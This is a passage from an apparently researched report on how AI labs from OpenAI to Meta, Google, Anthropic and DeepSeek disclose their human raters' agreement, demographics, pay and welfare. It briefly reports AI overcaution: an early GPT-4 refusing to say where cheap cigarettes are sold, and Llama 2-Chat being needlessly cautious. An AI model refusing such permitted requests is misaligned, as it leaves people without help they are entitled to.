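Later writers have nevertheless treated the 63% as agreement between raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) contrasts a 63% rate among Anthropic's annotators with 76% among OpenAI's, and says OpenAI selected its annotators for agreeing with each other. The 76% matches neither figure in the InstructGPT paper, and OpenAI's screening measured agreement with researchers. The 63% is easy to misread when each lab publishes one headline number, and the misreading makes Anthropic's raters look less consistent than anyone has shown them to be.

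Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found that Sparrow's raters agreed with each other 67% of the time, excluding ties, and called this fairly low. The raters were choosing among three answers, however, so 67% is stronger agreement than it would be with two.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Answers to choose from | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | Raters with researchers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
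| OpenAI, InstructGPT training raters | Raters with one another | Pairs, with ties allowed | 73% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic, first assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | Raters with one another | 3 | 67% | 0.44 |

The value for Sparrow is the Krippendorff's alpha that DeepMind reported. The other values assume chance agreement of 50%. After correction for chance, Sparrow's raters were about as consistent as InstructGPT's, although their raw agreement was almost six points lower. Anthropic's figure remains the lowest, but the table does not show how often its workers agreed with one another.

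LaMDA's ratings could have provided the best evidence about disagreement between raters, because several crowdworkers judged each answer. Five judged its quality, and Google counted it as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said so. Three judged its safety, and Google counted it as safe if at least two found no violation of each objective. Anthropic's comparisons normally had only one label, as did most of InstructGPT's. But Thoppilan and colleagues write that they did not examine patterns of disagreement in LaMDA's ratings. They also did little to compare crowdworkers' ratings with those of experts. They suggest that future work should allow for systematic disagreements arising from social and cultural differences.

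### What do the demographic surveys show?

Anthropic sent an anonymous survey to both groups of workers. Of the roughly 30 select workers, 28 replied, so the results cover almost the whole group. If there were exactly 30, between 63% and 70% of them were white, depending on the two who didn't reply. That range is far narrower than the one for any nationality in OpenAI's survey. Glaese and colleagues also surveyed Sparrow's raters, but their tables give percentages without the number of people.

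| | Anthropic select workers | Anthropic general workers | Sparrow raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 28 | 115 | Percentages only |
| Women | 46% | 52% | 54% |
| Under 35 | 46% | 25% | 48% |
| 55 or older | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| White | 68% | 82% | 81% |
| University degree | 71% | 64% | 100% (required) |

The select workers had the most influence on what the assistant was trained to treat as helpful, because Anthropic gave them its priority tasks. None was 55 or older, and only three were over 44. This shortage of older workers matters more than the group's ethnic makeup, given the differences between age groups that Petrova and colleagues later found. Averaging the two Anthropic groups would have hidden the shortage, because the general workers were considerably older.

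Ganguli and colleagues write that 79% of their red team identified as white, compared with a census estimate of 75.8% for the US population, and that 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9%. However, their table, which covers 115 of the 324 team members, gives 81.7% and 64.3%. Its counts are identical to those for the general workers in Anthropic's earlier paper, except for an extra line for other disabilities, so the two papers appear to report the same survey. Adding the 28 select workers to these 115 gives 79% white and 66% with a degree, so the text probably describes the two groups combined.

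With so few respondents, the small difference in the white share could easily be chance, but the difference in education is far too large for that. Only one person in the table identified as Hispanic, in a country where nearly one person in five is Hispanic. Some Hispanic workers may have chosen "white", since the counts suggest that each person could give only one answer.

About two thirds of the red team did not complete the survey, and there is no way to tell how many of the 50 most active attackers did. Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not study whether people from different groups attacked the models differently. OpenAI's anonymous survey had a similar drawback.

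Google offered an optional survey, also with names removed, to the people who wrote the safety conversations for LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues call the crowdworkers who labeled safety demographically diverse, but note as a limitation that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented and that the pool might not reflect the model's users. They attribute this to how the workers were recruited, and propose recruiting more broadly or correcting for it statistically.

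DeepMind's survey asked raters about their age, gender, ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and education. It was more detailed than OpenAI's, but it covered a pool that the entry rules had already narrowed. A third of the raters had a master's degree or a doctorate. Such people may be well suited to checking whether a quotation supports a factual claim, which was part of the job, but they cannot represent everyone who might use the model.

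### How did the labs pay and protect raters?

Of these companies, only Anthropic is known to have given actual pay rates in its 2022 papers. Ganguli and colleagues paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and found that they could complete at least two sets an hour. At two sets an hour, workers earned $15 to $19. A worker on the lowest rate who was slower than that would have earned less than California's $15 minimum wage. Upwork workers received $20 an hour. The researchers put the total cost of crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, about $1.54 per attack, which is consistent with these rates.

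Bai and colleagues say only that they tried to pay all of the assistant's raters significantly more than California's minimum wage. They raised the rate per task when slower models made conversations take longer, and often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who lost time to technical problems.

Glaese and colleagues cite a DeepMind policy of paying at least the living wage where a worker lives, and say that an independent ethics committee reviewed the rates. Thoppilan and colleagues say LaMDA's answers scored as more interesting than those written by crowdworkers because the workers had limited financial incentives and so had little reason to write interesting replies.

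Red-teaming exposes people to disturbing text, and both Anthropic and DeepMind measured the effects. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals with content moderation experience, warned workers about what they might see, and told attackers to stay within their own risk tolerance. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

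DeepMind asked raters whether tasks with harmful language had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it. They said yes in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) after trying to provoke the model, and in 13 of 209 (6.2%) after rating other people's conversations. Those who rated conversations had to start reading a conversation before they could decide to skip it, which may explain the higher rate. As at OpenAI, the employer ran these surveys, and people who found the work upsetting may have left before answering.

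To protect raters, DeepMind limited how much data it collected on sensitive topics and let raters skip rules without penalty, so it had fewer examples for some rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Training made Sparrow harder to provoke into breaking its rules overall, but brought no improvement on the rules with fewer examples. Glaese and colleagues suggest that the shortage of data was one cause. Another possible cause, they say, is that many of the raters who chose the best answers had never worked on the rule-breaking tasks, and may have rewarded answers that broke rules they did not know about.

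## What did Meta report about its annotators for Llama 2 and the models after it?

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, along with an assistant version called Llama 2-Chat. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's researchers complained that companies often fit products such as ChatGPT to human preferences in ways that were neither transparent nor easy to reproduce, and they described their own method in detail. The paper gives the exact pass marks for the tests Meta set its raters, but almost no information about who the raters were.

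### How did Meta choose its raters?

An appendix describes four tests:

- The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and took 50 minutes. Candidates needed 90% on part I to go on to the other two parts, where they needed an average score of 4.
- The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for their writing.
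- The third had 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers. Members of Meta's team answered the questions first, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26.
- In the fourth, candidates wrote answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts. Meta's team graded each answer, and the average had to be above 4.

The second and third tests measured agreement with Meta. The third required at least 27 matches out of 31, or 87%. OpenAI had used a lower cutoff of 75% for InstructGPT.

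That is a demanding standard. Suppose a candidate has the same chance of matching the team on each question. If that chance is 70%, the candidate would pass about once in 40 attempts. At 80% the chance of passing is 23%, and at 90% it is 81%. The researchers do not report how many candidates took the tests or how many failed.

### What did the raters produce, and who checked it?

For Llama 2, Meta's raters first wrote demonstrations. Meta set aside millions of examples from other organizations' datasets because a much smaller number from its own vendors gave better results, and it stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. The researchers then compared 180 of the human-written demonstrations with answers from the model trained on them. The model's answers were often just as good, so Meta moved more of its raters' effort to comparing answers.

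For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". In 14 weekly batches, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had for its first assistant.

Raters worked on helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, using a list of risks, such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice, and a list of tactics, such as role play and false premises. They then chose the safest answer. Raters who wrote demonstrations had to put harmlessness above helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, whereas OpenAI had told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data.

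Meta also had content managers review the raters' annotations and approve only those that met the guidelines. The managers could correct small mistakes, but they rejected anything that needed major changes.

Touvron and colleagues also removed every safety comparison in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer answer. They do not report how many they removed. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, but others may have come from raters who thought the safe answer was needlessly evasive. The researchers acknowledge that Llama 2-Chat is sometimes too cautious, and the excluded comparisons might have shown where raters saw this problem.

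### What did Meta leave out about the people?

The paper, including its appendix on rater selection, does not give the rater pool's size, country, vendors, pay or demographics. The table shows what the researchers state on each of the nine disclosure items.

| Disclosure item | What Touvron and colleagues state |
|---|---|
| Pool size | No figure for raters; over 350 people for red-teaming |
| Recruitment channel or vendor | Several vendors and platforms, none named |
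| Screening | Four tests with pass marks |
| Instructions | A summary of the guidelines, and the exact question for the helpfulness evaluations |
| Agreement | A chance-corrected coefficient for the evaluations; no figure for the training data |
| Demographics | None for raters; one general sentence about the red team |
| Pay | Nothing |
| Spread of the work | Three raters per item in the evaluations; nothing for the training data |
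| Task of each group | A description of each task, but not whether the same people did several |

Meta did not name its vendors, even though it found that data from different platforms and vendors could produce models of markedly different quality. Naming the vendors that did well, and explaining why, would have helped other developers.

The batch sizes give a rough idea of how many raters Meta used. The weekly total rose from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, which Touvron and colleagues attribute partly to new raters and partly to practice. They do not report how long a comparison took, but at five minutes each, the last batch would have needed about 520 people working 40 hours a week. At two minutes it would have needed about 210, and at ten minutes about 1,040. All three estimates are far larger than the team of about 40 behind InstructGPT.

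The red team consisted of employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors. It had experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. The researchers write that it also included people from a variety of socioeconomic, gender, ethnic and racial groups, but they give no breakdown. In the acknowledgments, they thank the raters collectively and name 15 internal leads who organized the work and checked its quality. OpenAI had listed InstructGPT's raters by name.

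### How often did the raters agree?

Touvron and colleagues report agreement between raters only for their evaluations of finished models, in which three people judged each item. For helpfulness, raters compared Llama 2-Chat's answer with another model's on a seven-point scale. For safety, they graded single answers from 1 to 5, and a grade of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

The researchers measured agreement between raters with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good, as in the comparison with ChatGPT, and highest when one was clearly better. Agreement on safety ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, with an average of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's answers.

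The safety figures look excellent, but they depend heavily on how Gwet's method estimates chance. Consider a simpler case in which raters only mark answers as safe or unsafe, and let p be the share they mark safe:

Gwet's chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

Cohen's chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

(The second formula assumes that both raters mark the same share of answers safe.) Suppose that share is 95% and the two raters agree on 92% of the answers. For the same judgments, chance agreement is 9.5% under Gwet's formula, which gives a coefficient of 0.91, and 90.5% under Cohen's, which gives a kappa of 0.16.

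This example is close to Meta's situation, since raters found violations in only about 4% of the answers from a midsize version of Llama 2-Chat. The researchers found lower agreement on models that broke the rules more often. Agreement could therefore average 0.92 even if raters disagreed a good deal about which answers were unsafe. Gwet defends the method by arguing that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everything falls into one category, so neither number is simply wrong. The researchers don't give a raw agreement rate, which would have helped.

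The best available evidence on the training comparisons is how well the reward model predicted them. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the rater's choice 63.2% of the time on Meta's helpfulness data. It did better on comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers (72.0%), although Meta had screened its raters for agreement and Anthropic had not. The most likely reason is that Meta's comparisons were harder. As Llama 2-Chat improved, raters more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of comparisons they marked "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply. The reward model picked the rater's choice in only 54.7% of the comparisons with that label, compared with 80.7% of those where the rater had marked one answer "significantly better".

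### How does screening for agreement change the agreement figure?

Screening raters for agreement with the lab also tends to raise their agreement with one another, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose the lab has a preferred answer to every two-way choice, and each rater independently picks it with probability m. Two raters agree if both pick it or both reject it:

agreement between raters = m² + (1 − m)²

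If each rater gives the lab's answer 70% of the time, two raters agree 58% of the time. If screening raises the 70% to 85%, they agree 74.5% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance rises from 0.16 to 0.49. These figures would be the same if the lab's answers were wrong.

If the candidates who failed the test were careless or had misunderstood the task, turning them away removes noise, and the increase in agreement reflects better data. But they may have held a different view. Suppose 60% of candidates always side with the lab on a question and 40% always take the other side. Two candidates chosen at random agree 52% of the time. If the lab turns away the 40%, agreement rises to 100%, and the figure no longer reflects that people are divided on the question.

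As a group, raters who scored at least 87% on Meta's third test would probably agree with the team less often than that in their actual work, because some people pass by luck and the work includes questions that the test did not cover.

A lab would have to give the same items to screened and unscreened people to measure the effect of screening. OpenAI came close to this with its held-out raters for InstructGPT, but those raters may have judged easier comparisons. Meta published nothing similar. Touvron and colleagues also do not state whether the people who evaluated the finished models had passed the four tests, so it is unclear how much screening affected the published coefficients.

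Choosing evaluators who share Meta's standards can also bias the results toward a model trained on those standards. Meta's researchers concede that their safety evaluations probably favored Llama 2-Chat for this reason. As a check, they used GPT-4 as a judge, since it had not received Meta's guidelines. OpenAI had used held-out raters for this purpose. GPT-4 preferred the final Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters preferred the largest version in only about 53% of helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. The two tests used different prompts, but their results don't suggest that Meta's human raters were unusually generous to its model.

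### What did Meta still report for Llama 3?

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its method of collecting preference data as similar to the one for Llama 2, and mentions more rigorous quality assurance and filtering. It does not mention the four tests, so Meta may have kept them, changed the pass marks or dropped them.

The main addition was an editing step. After choosing the better answer, a rater could improve it by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and asking it to try again. Some records therefore rank three answers, with the edited one first. Editing gave raters more influence, because they could add things that neither model had written. This made their education, expertise and native language more important, but the researchers report none of these in their account of the preference data.

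The new statistics describe the data, not the annotators. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, 7% were on coding, 6% were on reasoning and tool use, and 5% were in other languages. Meta gave only percentages this time, so readers can't tell whether it collected more or fewer comparisons than for Llama 2.

For Llama 3, Meta also trained only on comparisons in which the rater had marked the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues had found that raters agree more often when answers differ clearly, so discarding the close calls would make the remaining data more consistent even if the raters stayed the same. Meta gives no agreement figure for Llama 3's preference data, and readers would need to know whether such a figure covered the data before or after this step. Meta warns that annotators' personal biases, backgrounds and preferences can influence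 its evaluation results, but does not describe those backgrounds.

### What did Meta publish with Llama 4 and Muse?

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card instead of a long technical report. In the post, Meta said it had used earlier Llama models to judge its supervised training examples and had discarded more than half of them as too easy, but it did not say who wrote the examples. In the model card, Meta mentions human-generated data from vendors, combined with synthetic data, but again names no vendor.

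The *Meta Transparency Report*, by the Stanford research center CRFM, reviews what Meta has made public about Llama 4. It lists the sources of new human-made data, the instructions, and workers' pay, location and protections as "Not disclosed". Meta did publish the computing time for training (7.38 million processor hours) and the estimated greenhouse gas emissions (1,999 tons).

Meta released Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a break with the company's open-source strategy. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, more than 150 pages long, covers how Meta evaluated the model before release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on a July 2026 update, has a section in which the model, rather than people, gives feedback on the training data.

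Meta's most recent frontier release is Muse Wonder, from October 2026. (Muse Ember followed in November, but Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents it as a cheap model for routine work.) The announcement, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), is a six-minute blog post that refers readers to a model card for evaluation details. Its description of training covers reinforcement learning, a larger underlying model, a new data center and long-running practice tasks, but does not mention raters.

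Meta also has a notice about its training data that isn't tied to any one model. In it, Meta says it trains mostly on unlabeled data, and that any labels might indicate things such as sentiment, topic, safety or "human ratings".

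## What do the GPT-4, Gemini and Claude reports of 2023 and 2024 say about raters?

OpenAI had already stopped giving this kind of detail when Meta published the pass marks for its Llama 2 raters in July 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* came out in March 2023, a year after the InstructGPT paper, with a long system card on the model's risks.

Near the start of the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for giving no further details about the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. The list does not mention raters, but facts about them would fit best under dataset construction and training method. OpenAI gives both reasons for the whole list, so readers can't tell which of them, if either, applies to the number of raters or their nationalities. The company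 also planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI still had people who knew how to describe a rater pool when it released GPT-4. The report's credits say that Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, led the collection of instruction-following data, and they list four other employees with "human data" in their titles, including two product managers and an operations manager. OpenAI had thanked InstructGPT's raters by name, but it does not thank GPT-4's raters in the report's acknowledgments, which cover its staff, Microsoft, its outside testers and the collaborators who ran a simulated bar exam.

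### What did OpenAI still say about its labelers?

The main text of the GPT-4 report mentions labelers in two places. One is a footnote about a test comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and its developer service, collected one answer from each model, and asked labelers to judge whether the response was what the user would have wanted. It hid which model had written which answer and shuffled the order. Labelers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

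Hiding the models' identities guards against favoritism, and the sample is large enough that the sampling error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way if each prompt had one vote. But OpenAI does not state how many labelers took part, how they divided the prompts or how often they agreed with each other.

Without a figure for how often labelers agreed, readers can't tell whether the preference for GPT-4 varied by prompt or by labeler. If any two labelers would have made the same choice on every prompt, then GPT-4 was better on 70% of the prompts and GPT-3.5 on the rest, and a developer should find out which requests the older model handles better. If every prompt instead divided the labelers 70 to 30, two of them would agree only 58% of the time (0.702² + 0.298²), and the developer should find out which people prefer the older model.

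Agreement among the labelers matters more here because they were guessing what strangers wanted, whereas Anthropic's workers in 2022 had judged answers to their own messages. OpenAI also removed prompts with sexual content, hate speech and other sensitive material, so the 70.2% figure leaves out many of the requests people are most likely to disagree about.

In its other mention of labelers, OpenAI acknowledges that models can misbehave after RLHF when the instructions to labelers were underspecified. Such a model might give advice on committing crimes, or it might refuse innocent requests and hedge too much. The main text on GPT-4 doesn't show the instructions, although Ouyang and colleagues had published part of theirs.

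As part of its remedy, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself make some of the judgments. People wrote a rubric, and GPT-4 used it to classify each answer. In OpenAI's example, an answer could be a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with disallowed content, or a safe response that did not refuse. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing a set of requests known to be safe. OpenAI used this AI feedback alongside the reward model.

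OpenAI illustrates excessive refusals with a user who asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 declined to help. The released version advised against smoking and then suggested duty-free shops, among other places. Whoever writes a rubric can settle such cases in advance, so for this part of the training, a reader would learn more from facts about the rubric writers than about the labelers.

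Some of the feedback came from unpaid ChatGPT users, whose submissions OpenAI mentions on its web page *GPT-4* (2023). Even a full description of the paid labelers would therefore have covered only some of the people whose judgments influenced GPT-4.

The GPT-4 report compares the model's performance before and after RLHF. Its average score on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but it improved greatly on a benchmark of tempting falsehoods. It also became worse calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right. These results reflect post-training as a whole, so they don't isolate the labelers' contribution. They suggest that the undisclosed facts about labelers have more to do with how GPT-4 answers than with how much it knows.

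OpenAI disclosed a little more about the people who graded GPT-4's exam essays. For each exam, it used one or two qualified outside contractors with experience grading that kind of essay. It did not report how often two graders agreed.

### Who tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o?

OpenAI wrote much more about the outside experts it invited to look for dangers. It began recruiting them in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. In the system card, OpenAI lists 13 fields they came from, including chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare.

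OpenAI chose these experts for their earlier research or experience, and it acknowledges that this introduced bias. Many had advanced degrees or had worked in industry, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. OpenAI writes that their backgrounds probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also suspects that its way of finding experts favored risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

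Ouyang and colleagues were similarly candid about InstructGPT's raters in "Who are we aligning to?", but this disclosure about the experts is less precise. OpenAI gives no breakdown of the experts by country or education, though it had published one for InstructGPT's raters.

OpenAI also used training data from the experts to improve GPT-4's behavior, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for ways to make dangerous chemicals. OpenAI described the backgrounds of the more than 50 people who contributed to this specialized part of the training, but the main text does not describe the backgrounds of the labelers who compared ordinary answers.

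The acknowledgments name 41 of the outside testers and add that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists more than 80 red teamers. Only Sara Kingsley and Ciel Qi appear on both lists, so the group was largely new. Names are more useful for experts with public careers than for freelance raters, because a reader can look up what the experts have published and see which specialties were missing. A reader can learn little from freelance raters' names about their views or how OpenAI selected them.

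### What did Google report about Gemini's raters?

Google's *Gemini* (2023) is the technical report on the first Gemini models, and its current version also covers the chat service Gemini Advanced. Google describes the same sequence of training steps as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but human experts wrote only some of the example answers, and a model wrote others, which people sometimes reviewed or revised.

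Google says the value of human feedback depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it generated the candidate answers. This is useful to other developers, but it describes the material that raters saw, not the raters themselves. The main text does not give the size of the rater pool, the entry requirements or any figure for agreement.

Pay is the detail about raters that carries over best from earlier papers. Google writes that its contracts require vendors to pay workers at least the local living wage, and DeepMind had cited a similar policy for Sparrow in 2022. This is a firmer commitment than a statement of good intentions because Google can enforce a contract. However, Google gives no rates, countries or vendor names, so outsiders cannot check whether the vendors comply. Google also says its practices draw on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include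 technology companies and civil society groups.

Google devotes one sentence to its raters' demographics, saying that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". It does not identify the initiatives or report how diverse the groups were. DeepMind had published demographic survey results for Sparrow's raters.

Google's account of raters' welfare changed in a similar way. For Sparrow, DeepMind had reported how often raters said that harmful language had affected their well-being. For Gemini, people who judged harmful images received special training and had access to support, and Google limited how long they could do this work each day. Google says it monitors feedback from its raters closely, but the main text doesn't report whether these protections worked.

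Google discloses how many raters judged each item for one kind of training data, the translated examples used to adapt Gemini to other languages. It translated English examples automatically, had at least three raters judge each translation, and kept those that most of the raters considered accurate. LaMDA used a similar majority vote. But judging whether a translation is accurate is a narrower task than judging which answer is better, and Google does not state how many raters judged each preference comparison.

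Like OpenAI, Google got some of its judgments from a model. For safety training, it gave a language model parts of its content policies and had the model revise answers and choose between candidates. People also did some of this work, but Google does not report the proportions. Google itself decided to encourage the model to take no side on elections and other controversial subjects, which a table of rater demographics would not have shown.

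### What can readers learn from Gemini's human evaluations?

Google describes its evaluations more fully than its preference data. In a typical test, raters saw two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote each one. Google converted each judgment to a number between −1.5 and 1.5 and reported the average.

On coding, for example, Gemini Advanced scored 0.13 against the version of Gemini that used the smaller Pro model, with a margin of 0.02. Raters could have disagreed a great deal and still produced this average. If every rater had a strong preference, a score of 0.13 would mean that about 54% favored Gemini Advanced and 46% favored the other model. It could also mean that 9% strongly favored Gemini Advanced and everyone else saw no difference. A distribution of the ratings, or an agreement figure, would show whether many raters preferred the other model or almost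 none did.

In another test, people checked the facts in every answer. Additional training reduced the share of inaccurate answers from 6.7% to 3.8%. Google gives 95% confidence intervals for both figures, and their width suggests that people checked roughly 2,000 answers from each version. The intervals account for chance variation in which answers were chosen, but not for differences between fact-checkers. Google doesn't report how many people checked the answers or how often two of them agreed.

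Google gives much more exact figures for its own employees. To test Gemini Advanced, it recruited 164 of them from 65 offices in 24 countries, and they submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations, about nine each. For video prompts, it worked with an internal group of over 1,000 employees who represent 39 countries and regions and more than 85 languages. Google also mentions safety evaluations with more than 100,000 ratings in the same paragraph as the 164 testers, but does not state who made the ratings or how many people took part.

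Google disclosed some details about its outside testers. It collected feedback from 120 experienced users and prominent figures, and recruited another 50 experienced users through a vendor. It also gave independent groups access to the Ultra model for several weeks, choosing them for expertise in subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risks. These groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. The main text names none of these groups, whereas OpenAI had named most of its testers.

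The table compares the main texts of the GPT-4 and Gemini reports with the InstructGPT and Sparrow papers from 2022.

| Disclosure item | GPT-4, compared with InstructGPT | Gemini, compared with Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Pool size | Missing; about 40 in 2022 | Missing |
| Recruitment channel or vendor | Missing; Upwork and Scale AI in 2022 | Shortened to unnamed vendors; Sparrow's rules on country, language and education have no counterpart |
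| Screening | Missing; a four-part test in 2022 | Missing; practice examples and test items in 2022 |
| Instructions | Shortened to one sentence, about an evaluation | Shortened to a list of policy areas; 23 rules in 2022 |
| Agreement | Missing; 73% in 2022 | Missing; 67% in 2022 |
| Demographics | Missing; a survey of 19 raters in 2022 | Shortened to a general assurance; a detailed survey in 2022 |
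| Pay | No rate in either | Kept as a promise of a living wage, with no rate |
| Spread of the work | Missing; in 2022, most comparisons had one label | Three or more raters per translated example; nothing on preference data |
| Task of each group | Shortened | Kept in outline |

Google's report kept more information about raters than OpenAI's did, mostly assurances about how Google treats them. Neither report's main text includes a figure for how often raters agreed. This is the hardest omission for outsiders to fill, because measuring agreement requires at least two people's judgments of the same answers. Journalists can interview raters about their pay or find a vendor's name, but they would need the lab's own records to compare judgments.

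### What did Anthropic say about the people who judged Claude?

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. Time magazine reported that the company first trained it on text that came mostly from the internet, with some from licensed datasets and some that workers had provided. Anthropic then refined the model with two techniques, one of which was RLHF.

If workers provided text for the first phase of Claude 2's training, then paid people influenced the model before raters compared any of its answers. The workers' education and writing style could matter at that stage too, and a survey limited to the raters who compared answers would leave those workers out.

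The next generation, Claude 3, followed in March 2024 as three models called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic presents the *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) as an analysis of its evaluations, focused on capabilities, safety, effects on society and catastrophic risks. The company added some facts about evaluators when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June.

In an addendum to the card, Anthropic writes that it asked raters to chat with its models and evaluate them on a number of tasks, following instructions specific to each task. It reports that domain experts preferred the new model to Claude 3 Opus 82% of the time in law, and 73% of the time in both finance and philosophy.

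The setup resembles the one Bai and colleagues used in 2022, but the description is far shorter. The passage on Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentions instructions but does not quote them or give the number of raters.

The passage doesn't give the number of comparisons, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. With 50 comparisons in each field, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 93% for law and from 61% to 85% for finance, so the difference between the fields could easily be due to chance. With 500 in each, the intervals would be about 79% to 85% and 69% to 77%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

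It also leaves "domain experts" undefined. The term might cover both a law student and a judge, whom a reader would trust with different questions. In Coyne's terms, these experts supply evidence, so their qualifications matter most. An experienced lawyer can notice that a model has cited the wrong rule, an error that Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers would probably have missed.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 covers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a new Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its introduction lists another set of human feedback evaluations among the results. Anthropic was therefore still asking people to judge its models two and a half years after its first paper on the subject, even as it used AI feedback in training.

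### Did details about testers last longer than details about raters?

In 2023, OpenAI named most of its outside testers and described how it chose them and where they came from, as it had for its raters in 2022. The main text of its report gave none of this information about labelers. Google reported how many offices and countries its employees worked in, but not how many raters its vendors supplied. The contrast is less clear in Anthropic's addendum, which goes beyond a bare mention of raters by identifying some evaluators as experts in particular fields, but doesn't describe them in the detail OpenAI gave about its testers.

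Google disclosed least about the vendors' workers who produced and rated data, but its promise of a living wage covers them.

Testers and raters also influence a model in different ways, so facts about one group cannot replace facts about the other. A tester who tries to extract instructions for a chemical weapon can show that a model is dangerous, and a reader needs to know only the tester's field and experience to judge that work. A rater who compares two replies to a question about a family argument helps decide how bluntly the model will speak to everyone who asks something similar, which a reader cannot infer from the tester's credentials.

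OpenAI writes that it wants GPT-4's default behaviors to "reflect a wide swath of users' values", and that it wants public input on how far users may customize them. This goal is more ambitious than that of Ouyang and colleagues, who claimed only to fit a model to the preferences of one group of raters. To judge how close GPT-4 came, readers would need to compare its labelers with its users. The system card's information about outside testers is no substitute for information about labelers, and the survey of InstructGPT's raters dates from before ChatGPT existed.

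## What do the reports on reasoning models, from o1 to those of late 2026, say about raters?

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train such models largely with verifiable rewards, which means they reinforce the attempts that pass an automatic check.

People still have several jobs in this kind of training:

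- They write example solutions, which give the model a readable style of reasoning to start from.
- They build tasks, along with the correct answers, software tests or grading rubrics that a program or another model will apply.
- They judge qualities that no program can check, such as tone and many questions of safety.
- They try to provoke the finished model into harmful behavior.
- They check whether the automatic graders are right.

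For people who write chemistry problems and answers, qualifications matter more than age or nationality. Agreement still matters, and a lab could report how often two experts reach the same answer to a new problem, or how often a person and an automatic grader give the same verdict.

### How does a model learn from an automatic check?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. DeepSeek first built an experimental model called R1-Zero, which it trained to reason using only automatic rewards. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded answers that reached the correct final result or, for code, passed a fixed set of tests. It gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

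The training algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (ignoring the reward for format). Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

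R1-Zero trained for 10,400steps. In each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the program graded about 5.3 million answers in total, almost four times the number of comparisons that Meta's raters made for Llama 2. The model's accuracy on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

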